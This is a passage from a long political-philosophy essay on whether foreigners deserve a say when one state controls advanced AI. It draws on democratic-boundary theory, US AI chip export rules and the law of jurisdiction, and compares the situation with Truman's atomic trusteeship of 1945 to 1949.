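Goodin returned to the question in "Proximity Principle, Adieu", a chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), the opening part of a book edited by Archon Fung and Sean Gray. He argues that it once made sense for neighbours to vote together because they dealt with each other more often, more deeply, on more matters and with more certainty than they dealt with anyone else. In Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, a national electorate would have included roughly everyone affected by Japanese decisions and everyone bound by Japanese law. People's dealings no longer depend so closely on distance. States also write laws for foreigners abroad, such as laws against counterfeiting the state's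 currency or planning terrorism, so the all-subjected principle now extends beyond borders too. As a more modest step, the chapter suggests giving outsiders a vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them, much as federations divide powers between levels of government.

Critics complain that the principle expands without limit. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, and concludes that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted it for. If everyone is always owed a say, the principle can't help decide whether Canadians have a better claim than Kenyans to a say over some American rule. Goodin could reply that everyone may in fact be owed one. That is a fair reply to someone looking for the ideal, but it is not much use to a legislature that has to decide who can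 vote.

Unequal stakes are a more serious problem. A new model might put a call-centre worker in Manila out of a job and save an office in Oslo a few kroner a month. If people get votes because their interests are at stake, it is odd to give the call-centre worker and someone in the Oslo office equal votes. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) proposes weighting each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. Abizadeh proposes something similar for borders, with a greater say for foreigners who need to enter in order to have decent options and perhaps the greatest say for citizens. This is sensible in principle, but somebody has to measure the stakes. People in Oslo and Manila will disagree about the measurements, and choosing who settles that disagreement brings back the boundary problem.

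### Song's case for national electorates

Sarah Song, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks both principles treat democracy too much as a procedure. She agrees with Dahl that democracy contains a standard for who its members should be, and she finds that standard in political equality. Besides equal votes, this requires freedom of speech and conscience, and a real chance of influence, which depends on money, understanding complicated policies and having time for politics. It also requires some solidarity, because people who care nothing for each other have little reason to listen or to moderate their demands.

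People have come closest to meeting these conditions in territorial states. States protect rights, are the main place where solidarity grows, and give representatives a definite set of people to answer to. An electorate built on either principle would have trouble meeting the conditions because it would be enormous and, if each decision had its own set of affected people, its membership would keep changing. Voters who came together over medical AI in March and over data centres in April would have little time to learn to trust each other, and their representatives wouldn't know who might vote them out.

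Song also considers and rejects a worldwide electorate under a world state. The practical objection to holding a world vote on AI any time soon is very strong, because many voters live under governments that would punish them for voting against their wishes, so the result would partly reflect what those governments wanted.

Abizadeh concedes that no global demos exists, but he uses the idea of one as a standard for criticizing actual institutions. He compares the exclusion of foreigners with the exclusion of women from the vote, which he points out was undemocratic even while no institution recognized women as voters. The comparison works as criticism but is less helpful as a guide to action, because the states that excluded women already had working elections they could open to women.

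Song gives good reasons for Americans alone to elect the American government, but it doesn't follow that this government may do as it likes to everyone else. Her doubts about a world electorate are a problem for any government that claims to act for humanity, because if there is no such electorate, no election has authorized anyone to act for it. The many liberals who want separate states because they fear a world tyranny could also hardly welcome one state's control of advanced AI everywhere just because it holds elections at home.

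### Four things a controlling state might do

Both principles extend some claims beyond the border, but they disagree about which ones. Applied to what a government could do with advanced AI, they give these verdicts:

| Act | Do outsiders get a say under the all-affected principle? | Do they get one under the all-subjected principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model that displaces workers abroad | Yes | No |
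| Refusing foreigners access to a model | Yes, especially those who need it most | Usually no, unless the state threatens the foreigners themselves |
| Forcibly stopping a foreign AI project | Yes, including people whom the project endangers | Yes for Abizadeh, but no for Miller if enough options remain |
| Running a system whose failure could kill anyone | Yes, everyone | No |

**Displacing workers.** The call-centre worker in Manila has no claim under the all-subjected principle, because she loses her job without anyone in Washington ordering her to do anything. Many people will find that right. When Korean shipyards took orders from Scottish ones, few Scots thought they should have a vote on Korean industrial policy, though the all-affected principle implies that they should have had one. A defender of that principle can say that AI is different because a single model might take over much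 of a country's office work. The scale surely matters, but it makes a better case for Goodin's alternative of compensation, because a worker who has lost her wages needs money or a new job more than one vote among billions.

Refusing foreigners access to a model looks most like border control, since the state is keeping them away from something they want. But a border officer can use force on the migrant, whereas in June the Commerce Secretary threatened Anthropic with penalties, and the French engineer only lost access to the model. By Abizadeh's main test, the order didn't subject her to coercion, though he leaves open whether other ways of blocking people in advance might count. She would have a claim to a say in the decision if the state threatened to imprison foreigners who got around the order to obtain the model.

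Surprisingly, Miller's view may help her more than Abizadeh's. Because Miller considers what options people have left, his exception could cover those whose hospitals or power grids can no longer run safely without frontier models. Very few people were in that position in June, because other models were still on sale.

**Stopping a foreign project.** Suppose the controlling state wrecks a foreign laboratory's training run with a cyberattack and threatens to bomb the data centre if the laboratory tries again. This raises the same dispute as border control, with higher stakes. Miller could say that the engineers remain free to do anything except build that system. Abizadeh could reply that a law against murder also forbids only one thing, yet still coerces the people who live under it. Keeping the threat secret would not help the state, since Abizadeh holds that a secret directive authorizing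 force against someone subjects her to coercion as much as a published law does.

In another of Miller's examples, a neighbour keeps trying to force his way into a house, and the owner bars the door. Nobody thinks the owner needs the neighbour's vote first. Abizadeh agrees, because the owner is applying a law that the neighbour had a chance to help make. No comparable law forbids building dangerous AI, so a state that attacks a laboratory for building it is making the rule as well as enforcing it. If the laboratory were about to release something lethal, the attack might still be justified as self-defence. That would permit the state to stop this one project, but it wouldn't oblige anyone else to stop building.

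The all-affected principle also gives a say to people whom the foreign project endangers, and they could far outnumber those who want it to continue. The world might well vote to stop the project, which opponents of American control may not like.

The all-subjected principle is least believable when applied to a state running an AI system that could accidentally kill anyone. The state orders nobody abroad to do anything and threatens no one. Abizadeh's definition of coercion requires an intentional act, which an accident isn't. So under the principle, a Zambian who will never visit the United States gets a say over its border but not over an American AI system that might kill her. Supporters may answer that the principle concerns obedience, not danger. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find problems even in the best account of what it is to be subject to a law.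 But this case raises a simpler problem, because the people an accident would kill have a very strong interest in the decision whether or not anybody gave them an order. Republican political theorists would also call exposing people to this danger domination.

The all-affected principle includes people outside the state, but giving everyone a vote may be the wrong remedy. If 60 percent of humanity voted to run a dangerous AI system, the other 40 percent would be in as much danger as before. *Defining the demos* (2012) makes a similar criticism of the principle and argues for considering the limits on what anyone may do before asking who decides. On that view, people abroad can demand above all that nobody expose them to such a system, whichever electorate approves it. That can't be the whole answer, because almost any useful technology carries some risk to strangers. The people at risk can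 reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept and for what benefits, so they have a good claim to a say in that decision.

### Authorization in the philosophy of AI

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the Stockholm political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply the all-affected principle to AI. They hold that AI governance is democratic only if the people AI affects decide together what that governance is for. In their view, judging proposals only by results, such as less bias or a lower risk of catastrophe, takes the goals as given and overlooks who set them. Lazar and Pascal similarly complain that a few companies chose to pursue AGI without the public.

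They also point out that AI companies that talk about "democratizing" AI often mean only that more people can use it. Foreign users who regained access to Fable 5 in July could use the model again but gained no say over it.

Erman and Furendal also inherit the all-affected principle's difficulties. They ask for a say "on equal terms" for those affected but don't propose a way to weigh a displaced worker's claim against a casual user's. Their idea of a *democratic agent*, someone who makes policy on behalf of others with their authorization, is more useful for judging governments. The authorization can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments appoint the European Commission. Technology companies fail this test because nobody authorized them to decide for anyone. They might publish more, consult more widely and become what Erman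 and Furendal call "agents of democracy", but they would still lack authorization.

Erman and Furendal make this argument about companies, but it also applies to elected governments. An American president is a democratic agent for Americans, but he is one for Kenyans only if they, or some body they authorized, gave him that role. States do sometimes delegate authority in this way. In the Geneva Conventions, for example, they gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how warring parties treat people who never voted for it. No treaty gives the United States a comparable mandate over advanced AI.

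## Export rules on AI chips: one state's law applied in other states

American law already limits what companies in other countries may do with AI chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips. American companies design most of them, and factories in Asia make them with American machines and software. The US government has used this position to rank countries by how many chips they may buy and, since November 2026, to control whom a foreign data centre may serve.

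### The three tiers

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that covered every country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* controlled advanced chips and also the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. A buyer's access to chips depended mainly on its country:

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
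|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Britain and Germany | Few restrictions |
| Middle | About 120 countries, such as Poland, Israel, India and Kenya | Capped for each country |
| Bottom | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Barred |

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and twice that if its government gave the United States certain assurances. Orders of up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips did not count towards the cap.

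A data centre operator could also get its own allowance outside the cap by becoming a "validated end user". BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists conditions on ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, a standard for cloud services that hold the US government's sensitive data. A company in Nairobi that wanted to run a very large AI data centre would have had to meet a standard written for US federal agencies.

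In the official text, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It also expected the models to benefit health care and education around the world if trustworthy operators ran them securely. A trustee for humanity could share all these aims. But BIS also quoted the export control statute, under which national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science and technology. That aim would be odd for a trustee unless the American lead itself protected everyone else.

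Companies had 120 days to comply, and anyone could send comments. Foreigners therefore had published reasons and advance notice, which they did not get with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, but many governments still objected to the export rule.

The European Union's complaint was partly about its single market. Only ten of its 27 members appear in the top tier in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), so the framework divided a market in which goods are supposed to move freely. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, protested its placement in the middle tier. Ken Glueck of the American company Oracle made a similar point, noting that Israel and Yemen were in the same tier, according to Finance News Network's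 *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*.

These complaints are about which tier a country was placed in. Poland wanted to be in the top tier, and moving it there would have resolved its complaint without limiting Washington's power to set the tiers. China's commerce ministry did object to the power itself, saying that the United States was interfering in other countries' normal trade with China. China undercut this objection in October 2025 by announcing that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, though it suspended the rule a month later.

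### What replaced the framework

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by making them second-tier. Foreign objections evidently mattered to the administration, if only because they could harm the United States.

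For a while the government preferred to trade chips for investment. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the United Arab Emirates got chips on the condition that it invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. A draft rule would have required anyone building a cluster of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country to invest in America, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026. Such conditions charge buyers for access to chips but do nothing to stop weapons or surveillance. In January 2026, BIS also began considering licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

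Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had also found they could rent them in Southeast Asian data centres. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against this, which took effect three days later and formally rescinded the old framework. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to the computing power of about 750 H100s.

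The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS thinks chips are especially likely to leak to China from there. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments each month. So Amazon can have new chips delivered to a site in Malaysia while a Malaysian company has to wait for a licence. BIS may exempt American-owned companies because it can punish an American parent more easily, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the limit on Chinese customers applies to American operators too. But the exemption puts local buyers at a disadvantage. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects it to affect research institutes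 and national AI projects that want their own chips.

WilmerHale also doubts that Congress gave BIS the power to make every part of this rule. BIS had lobbied for a bill on remote access, which the House passed in January, but it never became law. So one might ask whether American voters' representatives authorized this rule before asking whether the voters can authorize rules for Malaysia.

Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", although one bank estimates that the rule could, at worst, cut Malaysian growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to cooperate but did not accept that Singapore had a duty to obey. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports his position that Singapore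 does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use the city to get round them.

### How a factory abroad comes under American law

It is easy to see why American law covers a chip shipped from California. Most advanced chips, however, come out of factories in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. BIS covers these through the foreign direct product rule, which in fact is a family of rules in one section of the export regulations, BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024). Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes an AI chip for a Chinese company:

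1. The factory looks at how it made the chip. The chip passes the first test if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software. It also passes if an essential machine in the factory is itself such a product, so a single etching tool can be enough.
2. The factory checks whether the chip is of a kind that the rule covers, which for AI chips depends largely on computing power.
3. It then checks where the chip is going and who will get it. A Chinese buyer meets this test.
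4. If all three answers are yes, the chip is "subject to" the American regulations even though every part of it is foreign.
5. The factory looks up whether those regulations require a licence for this sale. If they do, it has to ask Washington for permission to ship a Taiwanese product to China.

An older test, called *de minimis*, depends only on how much of a product's content is American. The direct product rule depends on how a product is made, regardless of its content, as the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) explains in a column for exporters. Since almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the rule covers almost every advanced chip. In 2020 the United States used a version of it to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

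American officials can't arrest a factory manager in Taiwan, but they can enforce their export rules there by putting the factory on a list of companies to which nobody may send American goods without a licence. The factory would soon run short of spare parts and software updates.

### What the law of jurisdiction settles

In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. France protested that only French courts could try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, forerunner of the International Court of Justice, split six to six and decided for Turkey on its president's casting vote.

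The judgment separates making law from enforcing it. A state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without permission, but it has wide freedom to make laws about people and events abroad unless some rule of international law forbids it. Many lawyers now think this second part too generous. In practice, a government defending a law of this kind points to one of several accepted links:

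- **Territory:** the conduct, or some part of it, takes place inside the state.
- **Nationality:** the person or company belongs to the state.
- **Effects:** conduct abroad causes substantial harm inside the state. An American court relied on this in 1945 to apply antitrust law to a deal that foreign aluminium producers had made abroad.
- **Protection:** the conduct threatens the state's security or basic functions, as when someone abroad forges its currency.

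Territory and nationality give little support to an American rule about a Taiwanese factory's sale to a Chinese company. A Dutch court considered other grounds for jurisdiction in a 1982 case. President Reagan had forbidden foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology, to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, had promised a French buyer equipment for use in the Soviet Union, but cited the ban and did not deliver it. The court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. It found no direct harm inside the United States and held that the protective principle did not cover this kind of foreign policy interest. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

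The legal case for the chip rules is stronger than the case for the pipeline ban was, because the United States can point to military and cyber risks to itself. Lawyers could dispute whether 750 chips' worth of rented computing in Malaysia is a close enough threat. But even if the United States won that argument, it would show only that Malaysia has no legal complaint about Washington's making the rule, not that a Malaysian company has a moral duty to obey it. The *Lotus* dispute was between France and Turkey, and the judges did not have to decide whether Lieutenant Demons had a duty to obey Turkish law.

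Lawful jurisdiction can't by itself create a duty to obey, because two states can have jurisdiction over the same company at once. Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* notes that China's commerce ministry warned in 2025 that companies carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips might break Chinese law. If China takes the same position on the new US rule, the operator of a Singaporean data centre could face two contradictory orders, each defensible under the law of jurisdiction. The operator would have good reasons to fear both governments, but it is hard to believe that it would wrong one of them whatever it did.

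### Brilmayer: the same theory at home and abroad

The American international law scholar Lea Brilmayer thought the usual discussion of such cases overlooked the people on whom states act. In *Justifying International Acts* (1989), she argues that a state acting abroad exercises power over individuals there, as well as dealing with their governments. It therefore has to justify that power by the same political theory that justifies its power at home. If that theory limits what the US government may do to a person in Ohio, the government can't ignore those limits merely because a person lives in Penang.

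Applying American chip export rules in other countries is uncomfortable for Americans, whose Declaration of Independence derives a government's just powers from "the consent of the governed". The owner of a data centre in Penang never consented to American government. John Locke's argument that people consent tacitly by living in a country and enjoying its protection can't apply to someone who lives elsewhere. Brilmayer argues that tacit consent can't create a state's territorial authority even at home, because staying in a place counts as consent only if the state already has the right to tell people there to accept its laws or leave.

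Voting has a similar limit. Losing voters have reason to accept an election because they took part in it, but the owner in Penang had no part in this one. She still has a stronger claim to a say than the French engineer who only lost access to Fable 5, because the chip rule puts duties on her and threatens her with penalties. The all-subjected principle concerns people in that position.

A defender of the rule could say that the buyer consented by buying the chips. This is plausible for new purchases, since the seller must now warn the buyer that a later change in the chips' use may need American permission. It is much less plausible for chips bought earlier, because the buyer can't have agreed to terms that the seller's government hadn't yet announced. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can fall under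 the new requirement if the owner changes how it uses them. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule has always required licences where a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, which surprised many people in the industry.

Brilmayer's argument permits some acts abroad, but it favors justifications that could also hold for a foreigner, most obviously preventing serious harm. People have a duty not to help build a biological weapon whether or not they can vote in American elections. That duty comes from the harm, so it would be just as strong if Portugal had written the rule, and it extends only as far as the harm does. It might cover renting computing to the Chinese military, but probably not renting the same computing to a Chinese maker of translation software. BIS instead mostly goes by where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, though it exempts systems that only recommend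 products or content.

Thomas Nagel's "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005) gives a reason to reject Brilmayer's starting point. Nagel argues that a state owes its own members a special justification because it makes laws in their name and expects them to accept and uphold those laws. It owes foreigners less, he thinks, because it merely enforces its immigration rules against them without asking them to accept those rules. This may be right about immigration, but it fits the chip rule badly, because BIS asks foreigners to help run the system. It expects foreign data centres to investigate who owns their customers and give the results to their suppliers, and it advises companies that have broken the rules to report themselves.

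### The price of entering a market

The European Union also makes AI rules for foreign companies such as OpenAI, whose American shareholders cannot vote for the European Parliament. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the EU, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

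Most people will find the European law easier to accept than the chip rule. The product goes to Europeans, whose representatives wrote the law, and a Korean developer who sells only to Koreans can ignore it.

Defenders of the chip rule can say that it is a condition of entry too, because nobody has to buy American chips. Okun and Viterale quote Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who sums up Washington's message as a choice between the best American chips and Chinese customers.

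But the AI Act mainly regulates what a company brings into Europe, while the chip rule regulates what a Malaysian company does for a Chinese one in Malaysia. As in June, the US government is blocking a trade between others, but this time neither party is American. That takes more justification than restricting what enters one's own market, just as a landlord needs a much better reason to forbid tenants to work for his rival than to forbid them to smoke in his flat.

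A condition for entering a market still needs some justification, because it can affect people elsewhere. Under the AI Act's preamble, developers who sell in Europe should respect European copyright rules in training, even if they trained the model in Texas, where the law differs. The EU has about 450 million people, so staying out is expensive, and a company may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Users in Kenya would then get a model shaped by a law that neither they nor their government helped make. The EU can fairly answer that the company chose to apply its rules everywhere, but this answer is weaker when the alternatives would cost the company more.

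A data centre that gives up American chips may still be subject to American export law. The main alternative is Huawei's Ascend chips, and on the day the administration withdrew the framework, BIS warned that using them anywhere in the world could break that law, because they were probably made with American technology.

The US government would have less to justify if it left enforcement to other countries' own laws. Japan has controlled its own exports of chipmaking equipment since 2023, and some of the American direct product rules exempt shipments from Japan. Japanese voters who dislike those controls can at least vote against the government that imposed them. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in 2025, so the same arrangement could in principle work there. But the November rule also provides for import restrictions and blacklisting as possible responses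 to countries that tolerate evasion, and a law passed under that threat is weak evidence that the country's voters agree with it.

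## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949: a democracy that named itself trustee

The chip rules are based on the assumption that the US government can be trusted to decide who gets a dangerous technology. President Harry Truman openly made a similar claim in 1945, when the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb. Its monopoly lasted four years, long enough to compare his promises with his government's actions.

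### Truman's promise

On 9 August 1945, the day the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki, Truman gave a broadcast, published as *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* (1945). He said the bomb was too dangerous "to be loose in a lawless world", so the United States, Britain and Canada would keep secret how to make it until there was a way to control it. "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force", he said, to prevent its misuse and make it serve mankind.

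Truman returned to the idea of trusteeship on 27 October 1945 in New York's Central Park, on the day he reviewed 47 warships in the Hudson. According to *Time* magazine, he called American possession of the bomb "a sacred trust", said it threatened no nation, and added that thoughtful people everywhere knew the United States would not violate that trust. *Time* noted drily that the Russians, who did not yet have any plutonium, "would have to trust the peace-loving U.S." Stalin did not trust the United States, and American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* says he saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union.

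There was a good case for Truman's position. The United States had built the bomb for fear that Germany would get one first, and by August 1945 someone was going to have it. Publishing the designs would have given them to Stalin and to every later dictator. Truman also said he was holding the bomb only until a system of control existed, which is a much smaller claim than a right to keep it indefinitely.

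But Truman could hardly say that voters had authorized any of this. Americans had elected him vice president in November 1944, when almost none of them knew about the bomb, and he became president because Franklin Roosevelt died. Kelley's condition that voters must have had a chance to consider major changes counts against Truman more than against any president who has dealt with AI. If wartime secrecy was unavoidable, his justification was the emergency.

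### A British veto that Congress didn't know about

One foreign government, Britain's, did have a say. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had signed a secret agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943, which Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces. They promised that neither country would use the bomb against third parties, or share information about it with them, without the other's consent. In July 1945, British officials consented to its use against Japan.

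So by its own president's word, the United States could not lawfully use its most powerful weapon unless another country agreed. That is a stronger check than any foreign government has today over American decisions about AI. But the bargain was between two partners and excluded everyone else, including the Japanese. The partners weren't equal either, since Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

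Few elected politicians in either country knew about the agreement. Herbert Morrison, who had sat in Churchill's War Cabinet, told the House of Commons in 1954 that the War Cabinet had never been informed of it (Hansard, 1954). Churchill replied that he had sent a telegram, but conceded that it might have gone astray.

In September 1944 the two leaders signed another paper, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which used the British code name for the project. They agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. They also rejected a suggestion to tell the world about the bomb as a step toward international control, and ordered enquiries into the physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged a similar approach. When Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible had no authenticated text of the paper. The State Department's Office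 of the Historian notes that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

Congress then ended the collaboration without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. Truman had asked for a law in October 1945, warning of what atomic force could do "in ignorant or evil hands" (Truman Library, 1945). The Atomic Energy Act, which he signed on 1 August 1946, put American atomic work under a civilian commission. It also barred officials from exchanging information about industrial uses with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. Its secrecy rules covered weapons, and it made no exception for Britain. The law's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that he would not have pressed for it in that form if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

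When leading members of Congress learned of the agreement in 1947, they were appalled that a foreign country had a veto over the American bomb. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of information. By then the British government had decided to build its own bomb.

The Act was in line with public opinion. In September 1945, 85 percent of Americans told the National Opinion Research Center that the United States should keep sole possession of the bomb for as long as it could, according to the historian John Lewis Gaddis. Some of them may have believed that American secrecy was safest for everybody, so the poll doesn't prove that they were selfish. But public opinion gave members of Congress a strong reason to vote against sharing and almost no reason to care what the British had been told. The more closely Congress represented American voters on this question,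 the harder it became for Truman to keep faith with Britain, his country's closest partner, let alone with humanity as a whole.

### The offer to hand over the bomb

The best evidence that Truman meant what he said is that his government offered to give up the bomb. In November 1945 he read out a joint declaration with Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada, which called for a United Nations commission to work out international control (*The President's News Conference Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration*, 1945).

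A panel under David Lilienthal then drafted a plan for Dean Acheson's committee at the State Department, based largely on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's ideas. According to a US Energy Department history at OSTI, the panel proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the important work in atomic energy. Inspectors would probably fail to catch cheats in dozens of national programmes, but if only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else found running one would obviously be breaking the rules.

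Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, took a version of this to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he set out roughly this order of events:

1. The United States tells the commission enough for it to understand the proposals.
2. Governments ratify a treaty that sets up the Authority, and the United States gives the Authority the further information it needs to start work.
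3. The Authority takes charge of uranium and thorium supplies and of dangerous plants, in stages. At each stage the United States gives up as much national control as that stage requires.
4. Once the system works and punishments for violators are in place, everyone stops making bombs. Governments dispose of existing bombs under the treaty, and the Authority receives all the knowledge needed to produce atomic energy.

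Baruch put much more weight on punishment than Lilienthal's panel had. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the panel's scheme as relying on openness and cooperation. Baruch wanted swift penalties and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them.

This would have removed the American veto over such penalties along with the Soviet one, so it was a real offer to submit to others' judgment. The United States risked little by making it, however, because most UN members in 1946 were friendly to it. Delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time, while most American newspapers welcomed the plan. Americans who wanted to keep the secret could apparently accept giving it up on terms this strict.

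The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). All countries would ban the bomb at once, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Each state would punish offenders on its own territory, and the Security Council veto would remain.

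Under Gromyko's plan, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have given them up before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to outsiders while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept them if the process had broken down halfway.

The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, gave the best answer to Gromyko. According to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he pointed out that thirty countries had signed a ban on gas and germ warfare in 1925 and that the major powers had kept researching both. But Gromyko also had a fair complaint, because the United States was setting the conditions on which it would stop being trustee. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told the commission no country had the right to say "either accept our plan or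 we will refuse to conclude the convention".

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, according to a US government chronology held by ICAAD, a human rights group. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. This was the closest that outsiders came to authorizing anything, and the ten included Brazil, Egypt and Mexico as well as American allies. But they had voted for an international authority, not for the United States to keep the bomb if no such authority came about. Much of Asia and Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

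The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, which never came. A better offer might also have failed. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, doubted that a deal was possible or even desirable. Papers Past's *Collective Security* reports that Truman told Congress in January 1947 that the United States sought no monopoly and asked only for adequate safeguards. Meanwhile, the American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to well over a hundred by 1949.

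The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had predicted in 1944 that the country's lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They concluded that the United States should seek international control early, while it still had something to offer.

### Whether it was a trust

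Truman appointed himself trustee, but self-appointment doesn't by itself invalidate a trust. In English and American law, an owner can turn his own property into a trust simply by declaring that he now holds it for someone else. The declaration binds him because he can't revoke it (unless he reserved the right to) and a court will enforce it.

A trust also needs identifiable beneficiaries, and Truman named mankind as the beneficiary. Courts usually reject a private trust for so vague a class, because nobody in particular could sue if the trustee cheated. They do allow charitable trusts for the public at large, because a public official, such as an attorney general, can sue on the public's behalf. Mankind had no such official in 1945, though the UN commission could have become one if the great powers had let it.

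Loyalty is the duty to put the beneficiaries' interests ahead of one's own. Truman said in the August broadcast that he had used the bomb to save the lives of "thousands and thousands of young Americans", and that he would go on using it until Japan could no longer make war. One would expect an American president to think this way, and many people believe he was right. But the inhabitants of Hiroshima were also part of mankind. A trustee who is also a beneficiary must treat the other beneficiaries even-handedly, and Truman did not claim to have weighed Japanese lives equally with American ones. It is hard to see how any wartime president could have done so, which is a reason to doubt that one can be mankind's trustee.

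Truman's government gave outsiders some account of itself. It published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and Baruch had to defend the American plan in front of eleven other governments. Those governments could question him, but they couldn't inspect an American bomb plant or learn how many bombs the United States had, and neither could most of Congress. Only Americans could remove the trustee, and in November 1948 they voted to keep Truman in office.

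In one place, the United States became a trustee in the legal sense. Early in 1946 an American commodore asked the 167 people of Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, to leave their homes so that the navy could test atomic bombs there "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". They left, and the first test took place on 1 July, while the commission was discussing Baruch's plan. In 1947 the Security Council made the United States trustee of the Marshall Islands and their neighbours. Unlike Truman's trust, this one had named beneficiaries, a written duty to protect them against the loss of their lands, and a supervisor, the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. In 1948 the United States tested three more bombs on another atoll, Enewetak, after moving the people who lived there.

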